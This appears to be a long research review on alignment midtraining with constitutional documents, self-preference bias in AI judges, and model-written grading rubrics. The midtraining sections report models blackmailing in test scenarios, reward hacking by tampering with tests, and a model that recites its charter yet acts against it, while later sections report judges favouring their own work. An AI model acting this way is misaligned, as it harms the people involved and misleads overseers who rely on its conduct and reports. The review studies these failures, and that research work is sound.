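The researchers had generated the documents from the same questions, so the 9% rate is weaker evidence than it appears. But on a held-out set of questions from a textbook, the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%. The benefit remained after SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the finished models scored 34% without the documents and 9% with them. In these tests the models only chose between two written options, so the results may not carry over to tasks like running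 a company's email.

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about the constitution itself. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, then split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It drafted several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote every draft, and another step scored it against the constitution. In the prompts, Kutasov and colleagues asked for some documents critical of the constitution and banned names that models overuse, such as Chen and Sarah.

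These documents taught the contents of the constitution better than the same material did when Claude turned it into questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The documents' advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mixture that emphasized fiction more cut it from 65% to 19%. In many of the stories, an AI has a difficult conversation with a user, sets reasonable boundaries and doesn't berate itself over mistakes. None of the stories is specifically about blackmail. The researchers aimed to portray good mental health, but they admit that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

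The 19% is not directly comparable with the 3% for answers that gave reasons, because the 3% was an average over three tests and started from 22%. Even so, the documents look like a much less efficient way to stop blackmail than the advice data. They are appealing because they can describe a whole character, including parts that no chat example shows.

The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained some versions of a small Claude model on constitutional documents and left others without them, then used reinforcement learning to train all of them on exercises in avoiding harm. The versions that had started with the documents continued to do better. In another experiment, adding useless tools and more varied instructions to similar exercises made the models improve faster on the blackmail tests. This fits the view that the original problem was a lack of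 variety in safety training.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack, meaning to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, if its training rewarded that. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail-type tests, but other situations might still bring out harmful behaviour. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and other companies may get different results with their models. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what "you" believe, an odd gap that persisted even in Opus 4.5.

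### Results at other companies

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mostly negative results. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice's documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. On Tice's own questions, the documents had the expected effect, though a smaller one. On more realistic chat tests, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs mostly led to similar scores, at or above those of a model that had seen neither. On agent tests, the three models had about the same average scores.

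OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped in chat by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. That would also explain Tice's puzzling result that the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up less misaligned after post-training than the one with no added documents. But OpenAI deliberately left out all safety training, so no later training encouraged the model to act on the documents.

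Google DeepMind tried both chat data and documents on Gemini 3 Flash. Chat data improved the model on all four alignment tests, with gains from mild to significant. Documents improved it on most of them and often added to the effect of the chat data. It took the researchers weeks to get any benefit from documents, and their attempts often damaged the model's other abilities. Early models could list the desired traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation. Results improved when the researchers used a fuller description of the traits, which explained how to trade them off and when not to follow them.

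A smaller study suggests that the effect can fade easily. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that portray concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so even the initial comparison is better evidence about the two procedures as people normally use them than about the effect of format.

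### Model Spec Midtraining

Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Li and colleagues (2026), uses documents to control what a model learns from later examples. A model spec is a document like a constitution, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and chat training. The idea is that examples of behaviour usually fit several motives, but a model that has already read why an AI like it behaves that way should learn the intended one.

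In one experiment, every model trains on the same examples favouring cream cheese. Before that, one model trains on documents that connect this taste with affordability, and another trains on documents that connect it with America. If the method works, the cheese examples should make the first model place more weight on affordability in general and make the second more pro-American.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this on six open models. They point out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American with no help from the cheese. To isolate the joint effect on a trait *T*, they calculate

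$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the documents alone, 42% with the cheese examples alone, and 70% with both. The documents add 15 points and the examples add 2, so their separate effects would bring the rate to 57%. The remaining 13 points are the joint effect.

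Six of the twelve joint effects were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The effects also varied by model. In Llama, the joint effect was 16 points for America and slightly negative for affordability, while in Mistral Nemo it was 1 point for America and 20 for affordability.

The method did better on blackmail and similar tests. Li and colleagues had reported that the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 misbehaved 68% of the time initially, 48% after training on good answers with reasoning, and only 5% when it was trained on the documents first. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they got 67%, 48% and 3%. This close match shows that the benefit of the documents is not limited to Anthropic's models.

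### A charter for trading ships

For their main experiments, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Under one motive, the clerk follows a charter. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, holds any required specialty and has made fewer than three voyages that week. Among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year goes first, and further rules break ties. Under the other motive, the clerk picks the cheapest crew.

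In one example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and charges 405 coins in total. The other four crews have skills of 2 or 3, and the cheapest of them, Uvara, charges 510. A clerk following the charter and a clerk trying to save money would both choose Kest, so the example doesn't distinguish between the two motives. If Kest's fixed fee were 160 coins higher, its total would be 565. The clerk following the charter would still choose Kest, but the one trying to save money would choose Uvara.

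The researchers trained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. After general chat training, every model learned the task from 8,192 examples. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter when the two motives conflicted.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
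|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |

When the examples were ambiguous, models trained on the documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, and using five times as many tokens of documents made little difference. The effect was smaller in the other direction. Models that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after 164 examples that favoured the charter.

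The documents are stronger than the 2% figure suggests. Only the 164 examples in that 2% gave any information about which motive was right, because the other 98% fit both. Minimising cost would get all 8,192 examples right, while following the charter would get those 164 wrong, so a model that switches to profit has found the rule that best fits its training.

A further test weakens this defence. The researchers trained models on a mixture in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. The documents had little influence here either, even though neither rule fits all of these examples and the documents might have decided between them.

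The change was not apparent in conversation. The model trained with 164 profit examples showed as much knowledge of the charter as the one trained without them. It recited the rules when asked how it would choose a crew, and said it preferred following rules to making money, about as often as the other model. But it then gave the voyage to the cheapest crew. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning before picking the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

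### Rules the examples leave out

The charter has seven rules for choosing between crews. In another experiment, the examples all followed the charter but required only five of the rules, and the researchers tested the models on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two in 53% of cases after training on the documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models learned the other five rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

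Even these gains depended partly on demonstrations. The documents included worked cases in which a clerk applied the two missing rules, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those cases with general descriptions. In a test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers used ambiguous examples and removed the worked cases for every rule. The documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65% with worked cases, but only to 37% without them. This matters because developers hope to use documents for situations they can't demonstrate.

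Fine-tuning could even weaken what the documents had taught. Baines and colleagues also made up a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and the word AND must be in capitals. They described all its rules in documents, then fine-tuned models on programs that followed only some of them. In the largest model, use of the rules those programs followed rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the others fell from 75% to 50%. The model may have learned from the programs that good Python 4 code doesn't use the other rules.

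### Why the results differ

The amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic used over 300 million tokens and saw steady gains from adding more, while Baines and colleagues used up to a billion and found that 164 examples still outweighed the charter. Anthropic's models may be larger or better trained, and Baines and colleagues say companies probably have more effective methods than the public ones their study copied. The study also trained most of its models only once, so some individual figures could be off by a fair amount.

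Later training probably explains more. Anthropic followed its documents with general chat data or exercises in avoiding harm, which were consistent with the constitution or did not bear on it. Baines and colleagues deliberately added examples that contradicted the documents. They found that documents help when later training is complete and correct, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that documents would outweigh a reward for cheating. So the two papers agree more than a reader might expect from their headline numbers. Documents seem to set a default for cases that later training does not settle, and blackmail was one of those cases for Claude.

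The rules missing from the trading examples were also open cases, but the documents had only a modest effect there. One likely reason is that the charter is arbitrary and pretraining didn't cover it. A clerk who knows that crews need enough skill can't work out that ties go to the crew with more deferrals that quarter. A model that has learned to be honest about records and to respect its overseers' decisions has a much better chance of working out that it shouldn't blackmail Kyle, because pretraining has already connected those ideas.

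The answers in the training data also differed: Claude's advice included long explanations, while each trading answer was a single line naming the crew. Baines and colleagues tried adding a phrase about upholding the charter to each trading answer, which had little effect, but the phrase did not explain the answer.

The best evidence for deciding between the two comes from their rerun of Li's blackmail experiment, which combined familiar values, reasoned answers and conflicting examples. With no conflicting examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of cases if it had been trained on the documents and 44% if it had not. When 2% of the examples conflicted with the spec, the rates were 31% and 65%. Most of the gap remained, but the model trained on the documents misbehaved about five times as often as it had with no conflicting examples. At 20% conflicting examples, it returned to its original rate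 of 67%. The other model tested, Qwen3, returned to its original rate only at 80%.

These examples were deliberate reversals of good answers, whereas the conflicts in a company's real training are more likely to be accidental, such as a coding exercise that a model can pass by tampering with the tests. A more direct test would be to give the constitutional documents and advice data to one of two copies of a model, train both copies on coding exercises with a known share of such flaws, and then measure both cheating on code and blackmail. If the copy that received the documents learned to cheat but still refused to blackmail anyone, the damage from flawed rewards would be limited to coding, and Anthropic's approach would look fairly safe. If that copy cheated and blackmailed while still reciting the constitution, as the trading clerk recited its charter, developers would have to find and fix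 the flawed exercises.

Another useful experiment would keep the trading ships but replace the arbitrary tie-breaks with familiar values, such as honesty towards customers and fairness to crews, and again leave two of the values out of the examples. Better transfer would support the idea that documents work by drawing on concepts the model already has. It would also mean that a value few people have written about needs its own demonstrations.

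## Do AI judges favour their own work?

AI judges often favour their own work, but controlled studies find much less favouritism than early studies reported, and some models underrate their own work. This matters because one model now often does several jobs. For Anthropic's advice data, for example, Claude wrote the dilemmas, answered them and then rewrote the answers to fit the constitution. A model that overrates its own text can let mistakes through at every step.

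Self-preference bias is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own or related models' output higher than the quality warrants. The bias is hard to measure without first establishing the output's quality, because a strong model that usually picks its own answer may be right.

### Telling bias from good judgement

Suppose a judge compares its own answers to 100 questions with another model's, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time. These verdicts are invented:

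| | Own answer correct | Other answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own | 76 | 8 |
| Judge picks the other | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

The judge picked its own answer in 84 of 100 cases. Its answer was correct in 80 of the 100, and it picked that answer in 76 of those 80. Any harmful bias has to be in the other 20 cases, where its answer was wrong but it still picked it 8 times, or 40%.

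Even that 40% may not be favouritism. The judge got these 20 questions wrong, so it probably finds them hard and may be bad at marking anyone's answers to them. A fairer test keeps the questions and correct answers but replaces the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer. If the judge picks the third model's answer in 7 cases, favouritism accounts for only one of its original eight mistakes, or 5 percentage points. If it picks that answer in 2 cases, favouritism accounts for six, or 30 points.

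### Why the bias matters more in training

Suppose a judge adds half a point to any answer written in its own style. Under the Bradley–Terry equation, that answer would beat an equally good one in another style 62% of the time. That could move a model up a place or two on a leaderboard.

In training, the judge's score becomes the reward, and reinforcement learning looks for whatever raises it. By the formula for RLHF, a bonus of *b* multiplies the odds of an answer in the favoured style by

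$$e^{\,b/\tau}$$

With *b* = 0.5 and a penalty strength τ of 0.1, that is about 148. A style that the starting model used in 10% of its answers would end up in 94% of them, even though it is no better. Real training usually stops before the formula's solution, but it moves in that direction.

Self-preference should do little harm when both answers in every pair come from the judge itself, because both receive the same bonus and only the difference between their scores matters. It does more harm when the answers come from several models, or when the model being trained can drift towards the judge's style. It also does harm when a judge checks answers against a list of criteria, because an answer that wrongly passes a criterion earns the full reward, so training does not correct the error.

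In an experiment on correcting biased labels, Xia, Xia and colleagues biased a judge towards text it would itself write. Its labels produced a clearly worse dialogue model than reliable labels did. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the result doesn't show how much harm an ordinary judge does.

### Recognising its own text

The best-known early explanation is that AI judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its summaries with those written by the other models and by people. When two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. They can't both have written the better summaries, so at least one was biased.

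GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. As a model got better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them rose almost linearly. Panickssery and colleagues thought that recognition probably caused the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

The researchers also told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of the two news collections, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the other, it made no clear difference. Llama 2 did not respond clearly on either.

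### Strong models are usually right, except when they are wrong

News summaries have no answer key, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the models' preference for their own work was justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, where every answer could be checked. It found that models which were better at a task were also better at judging it. These models chose their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

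But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because this situation is rare for a strong model. When they were wrong on mathematics and factual questions, stronger models were generally more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer. This is a problem for training because the judge is least reliable on the questions where the model most needs correcting.

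*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that larger models are *less* biased. It compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three unrelated models, which agreed with human choices on 74 of 100 pairs. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did, while the 14-billion-parameter version gave itself one 2.1 points higher.

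The results disagree partly because the teams counted different cases. The 86% covers only cases where the judge's answer was wrong, while the 2.1 points are measured over all comparisons, many of which a strong model should win. The tiny model may also have been guessing. A judge that picks at random gives itself a 50% win rate, so if its answers should win 8% of the time, it will appear to overrate itself by 42 points.

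### How much survives a fair control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by rerunning four earlier studies with a control like the one described above. Whenever a judge's own answer was the worse of two, they also had the judge compare the better answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. The control removed 89.6% of the apparent bias on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

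The table shows some of the results. The middle column gives the average probability that a judge chose its own answer when it was the worse one. The last column shows how much higher this was than the probability of choosing another model's worse answer.

| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, open-ended questions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
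| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |

The smallest Qwen model chose the worse answer half the time, whoever had written it, and under the older measure, every one of those mistakes counted as self-preference. On the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points more harshly than those of other models.

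The 89.6% average understates the remaining bias of some judges, because negative results cancel positive ones. On mathematics, the average reduction was almost 99%, but Qwen2.5 72B kept a bias of 20 points, while seven of the eleven models had results below zero. The large remaining biases are mostly in strong models, which developers are more likely to use as judges. Estimates for these models are also the least certain, because strong models make few mistakes to study. The mathematics figure for Qwen2.5 72B is based on 20 wrong answers.

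Another model's wrong answer could contain a more obvious mistake than the judge's, so Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though noisier.

### Bias under objective criteria

Vague questions such as "Which answer is better?" leave plenty of room for favouritism, so precise criteria might be expected to remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. Twelve judges decided whether each answer met each criterion. The measure of bias is a ratio:

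$$R = \frac{P(\text{judge passes it} \mid \text{judge's own answer fails})}{P(\text{judge passes it} \mid \text{unrelated model's answer fails})}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions like the one about commas, most judges scored between 1 and 1.3. On code, six of the twelve judges were over 50% more likely to pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely.

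GPT-5's large ratio may reflect only a modest number of errors in its own favour, because its verdicts on code were 97% accurate and it rarely passed any model's failed code. A strong model's bugs may also be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues allowed for this by comparing programs that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to mark. GPT-5's ratio was then about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and 0 in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect but not most of it.

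One likely cause is that a model which misunderstood a problem when writing a program will misunderstand it again when marking the program. This would also help to explain why GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass the failures of its relative GPT-oss-120B. Such an error doesn't require the judge to recognise its own work, but it makes the reward just as wrong. Recognition may still contribute. Among the nine open-weight judges, the ratio for code was 1.88 on programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 on those it failed to identify.

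HealthBench tests models on medical conversations, using criteria written by people. It has no program to check the answers, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five large models, adjusting for the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. The two Llama judges were less lenient towards their own failures than towards other models'.

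*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% when it judged only other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

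Newer models may have the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI described trying six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This may be poor judgement more than favouritism, because a judge that couldn't see what made the human work better might have preferred any model's output. In training, either fault would make the better human example lose, and the model would learn to produce more of what it already writes.

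### When the judge taught the student

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o awards its student 62% of the wins, and Gemini awards the same student 38%. GPT-4o's figure is 24% above the average of 50%. The score averages this excess over the two students being compared. It was 23.6% for small Mistral models taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, and it was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the data.

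| Relation of the judge to the data's author | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had learned from the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The teachers did not seem to recognise their students' answers. Their accuracy was around chance or below, although a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students had evidently picked up habits of style and format that the teachers favoured as judges but did not identify as their own. Leakage therefore doesn't seem to depend on the kind of recognition that Panickssery and colleagues described.

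The way a student learns also matters. Leakage was 23.6% after SFT on a teacher's answers but only 5.2% after DPO on its preferences, presumably because copying answers also copies their style. This complicates the finding by Sharma, Keh and colleagues that training on GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as training on its preferences. GPT-4 also graded the results, and leakage would have helped the models that had copied it. (Their use of the same prompt for labelling and grading would have helped the other side.)

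Leakage can make a training method look successful when it has only taught a model to write answers that a particular judge scores highly. A developer might generate data with GPT-4o, train a student model on it, and find that the student has improved when GPT-4o is the judge. Some of that improvement could disappear under a different judge.

### How much the remedies remove

Several remedies reduce the bias, but none removes it completely. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards those of a whole panel. The rows in the table use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

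| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five model families (Pombal and colleagues) | Leniency ratio for GPT-5's failed code | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Pulling judges towards the panel (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Judges' self-ratings relative to other judges' ratings | −21% to +56% | −15% to +4% |
| Rewriting both answers in one style (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B's excess win rate for itself | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
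| Removing stylistic cues (Li, Sun and colleagues) | Leakage score, GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Calibrating scores on held-out examples (Li, Sun and colleagues) | Extra errors in favour of GPT-4's students | 17.8 points | 7.3 points |

A less drastic change is to have the judge choose the better answer on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and then pick the answer that wins on most qualities. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with a large bias.

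Hiding the author's name takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models wrote no text, so judges had no writing style to recognise. When the models judged the selections without labels, seven of the ten gave their own a higher average score. But other judges also rated some of those selections highly, and two judges barely distinguished between selections, giving at least 81% of their ratings on each quality as one of two neighbouring scores. Once the researchers accounted for the other judges' ratings and excluded those two judges, no overall self-preference remained.

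They then labelled selections as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The label alone changed scores by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, and the true author made no measurable difference. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on the overall scores of research proposals. Asking a model to review "your previous answer" therefore adds a bias that a neutral prompt would avoid.

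Removing the label from an answer doesn't remove its style. Rewriting the answer helps remove the style, but the rewriting model may add stylistic patterns of its own. Neither simple paraphrasing nor prompting the judge to avoid the bias reduced the errors in favour of GPT-4's students.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found that this worked only for some models and tasks, and that Qwen models often became more biased. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on simple instructions, greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

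The falling leakage scores suggest that an unrelated judge avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies seldom disclose which models wrote their training data, so two models from different companies may be more closely related than they appear.

### Errors that judges share

Panels work best when their members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges passes 20% of the answers that should fail. If their errors are independent, a majority will pass only about 6% of those answers. If they all make the same errors, the majority will still pass 20%, so the panel costs more than a single judge and is no more accurate.

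Judges on real panels share some of their errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed, so "fail" was always the correct verdict. If the judges' errors had been independent, their agreement score would have been about 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. The five large judges scored 0.15 on code and 0.31 on simple instructions, so they tended to pass the same failures. Shared errors limit how much a majority vote can correct. They also affect any study that uses a panel as its answer key, including the HealthBench results, because a mistake that most of the panel makes is counted as the right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pulling judges towards a consensus could strengthen a bias held by the majority.

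Only evidence from outside the panel can reveal a shared error. For code, a developer can run the tests. For answers that only people can assess, the small sample of human labels used to correct a bias towards long answers can also measure self-preference. But a random sample is a poor choice when the judge is strong. If the judge's own answer is better in 90% of pairs, 200 human labels will include only about 20 pairs where it is worse. If the judge chose its own answer in 8 of those, the true rate at which it wrongly prefers its own answer could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The developer would learn more by asking people to label pairs where a test, a source or an unrelated judge suggests the judge's own answer is wrong.

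## Can a model write the criteria by which answers are judged?

A model can write criteria for judging answers, but if it sees only the request, it often leaves out the most important ones. It is much better at checking answers against criteria that people have written, even after accounting for its leniency towards its own work.

### From criteria to a reward

When a rubric serves as a reward, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

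$$f(P, R) = \sum_{k} w_k\, g_k(P, R)$$

Here *P* is the request, *R* is the answer, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*. The term *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't. In reinforcement learning, this total replaces the reward model's score.

Suppose a user asks for a three-hour walking tour of Lisbon for a group of elderly visitors. Answer A includes eight sights, one of them a castle at the top of a long staircase, and no rest stops. Answer B includes four sights on level streets and two café stops. The weights in this example are invented.

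| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes at least six sights | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives a time for each stop | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the history of each sight | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes rest breaks | 3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids stairs and steep streets | 4 | No | Yes |

With all five criteria, B wins 11 points to 7. But a model might write only the first three, because the user never mentioned breaks or stairs. A then wins 7 to 4, even though the judge answered every question correctly. Training on that rubric would discourage breaks, because they take up time that the model could fill with more sights.

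According to *RubricArmor* (2026), a bad answer can earn a high reward when the rubric omits an essential criterion or includes one that is too loose. For example, a single five-minute stop in three hours would satisfy "Includes rest breaks".

### Human criteria and the model's own

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the source of the criteria matters, using 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections in which people had already picked the better answer. Every pair was difficult in at least one of three ways: the request had several requirements, including unstated ones; the worse answer looked better because it was more confident, more neatly formatted or at least 1.5 times as long; or judge models repeatedly made reasoning errors when comparing the answers.

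Two experts independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into one rubric, usually of four to six items. Judge models then chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the request, or with the experts' rubric. The table shows how often some of these models made the same choice as people.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
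|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most judges did about 27 points better with the human rubric than with their own. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap, at 22 points.

Without a rubric, two of these judges did worse than guessing, but many of the pairs were chosen because the worse answer looked better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Support Vector Rubrics* that, without a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% on these pairs but averaged 87.0% on three general sets of comparisons. Human choices also define the correct answer here, so a rubric that favours an answer people rejected counts as wrong even if its reasons are defensible.

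The gap could come from bad criteria or from bad checking. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues had people and Gemini judge the same 100 pairs using human rubrics and Gemini's. People were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Gemini was right 83% of the time with human rubrics and 54% with its own. Accuracy fell by about 30 points when Gemini's rubrics replaced human ones, whoever did the checking, but by only 7 to 9 points when Gemini replaced people as the judge.

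More computation did not close the gap. When the number of rubrics GPT-4o mini wrote for each request rose from 4 to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%, and revising its rubrics repeatedly barely helped. With two of the experts' criteria per request, it reached 75.4%, and with eight, 85.3%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that a model's rubrics are consistent with one another but differ a lot from other models' rubrics. If so, a model that writes 32 rubrics may leave the same things out of all of them.

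### What models leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the experts' criteria. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. The best method started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria, which the researchers call hallucinated, matched nothing on the experts' lists.

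Most of the unmatched criteria were probably reasonable things to check, but they did not determine which answer was better. A generated criterion counted as a match only if essentially the same answers satisfied it and an expert's criterion, so a sensible but broader one failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was and put 17.9% of the models' criteria in the lowest category, compared with 10.1% of the experts'.

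The missing criteria often concern whether the model should do what the user asked at all. One user wanted Java code "to handle all the cases" of converting SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts' rubric required the answer to say that this is unrealistic and to state which cases the code covers. The model's rubric was written as if complete coverage were possible, and it required particular software libraries. As a result, an honest answer lost to one that falsely claimed to handle every case.

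Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts rewarded asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer based on a made-up rate of 3%.

The worst results were on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in only 25% of pairs using its own rubrics, compared with 91% using the experts'. The prompt probably explains much of this result, which seems to conflict with the evidence that models can recognise harm. It told the model to write a checklist for whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives", and a refusal is bound to fail such a checklist. Sun and colleagues used a different prompt with the same model and got 50% on the safety pairs, which is still no better than guessing. Accuracy on the whole benchmark rose only from 58% to 60%, so a better prompt doesn't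 solve the general problem.

### Criteria from sample answers

A model writes better criteria if it first sees some answers. Shen and colleagues tested this on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in areas such as reasoning and code. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics written from the request alone. When the model saw eight sample answers before writing its rubrics, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

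Their full method, recursive decomposition, reached 73.3%. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the method treats it as too broad and has the model split it. For example, "Suits elderly visitors" might become one criterion about stairs and another about places to sit. The method then discards duplicates and any criterion that scores a weak model's answers above a strong model's. It also gives less weight to criteria that tend to give the same results.

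These rubrics also worked as rewards in training, raising a small Qwen model's score on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, from 77.9% to 82.8%. Using an AI judge's direct preferences as the reward raised it to only 78.5%.

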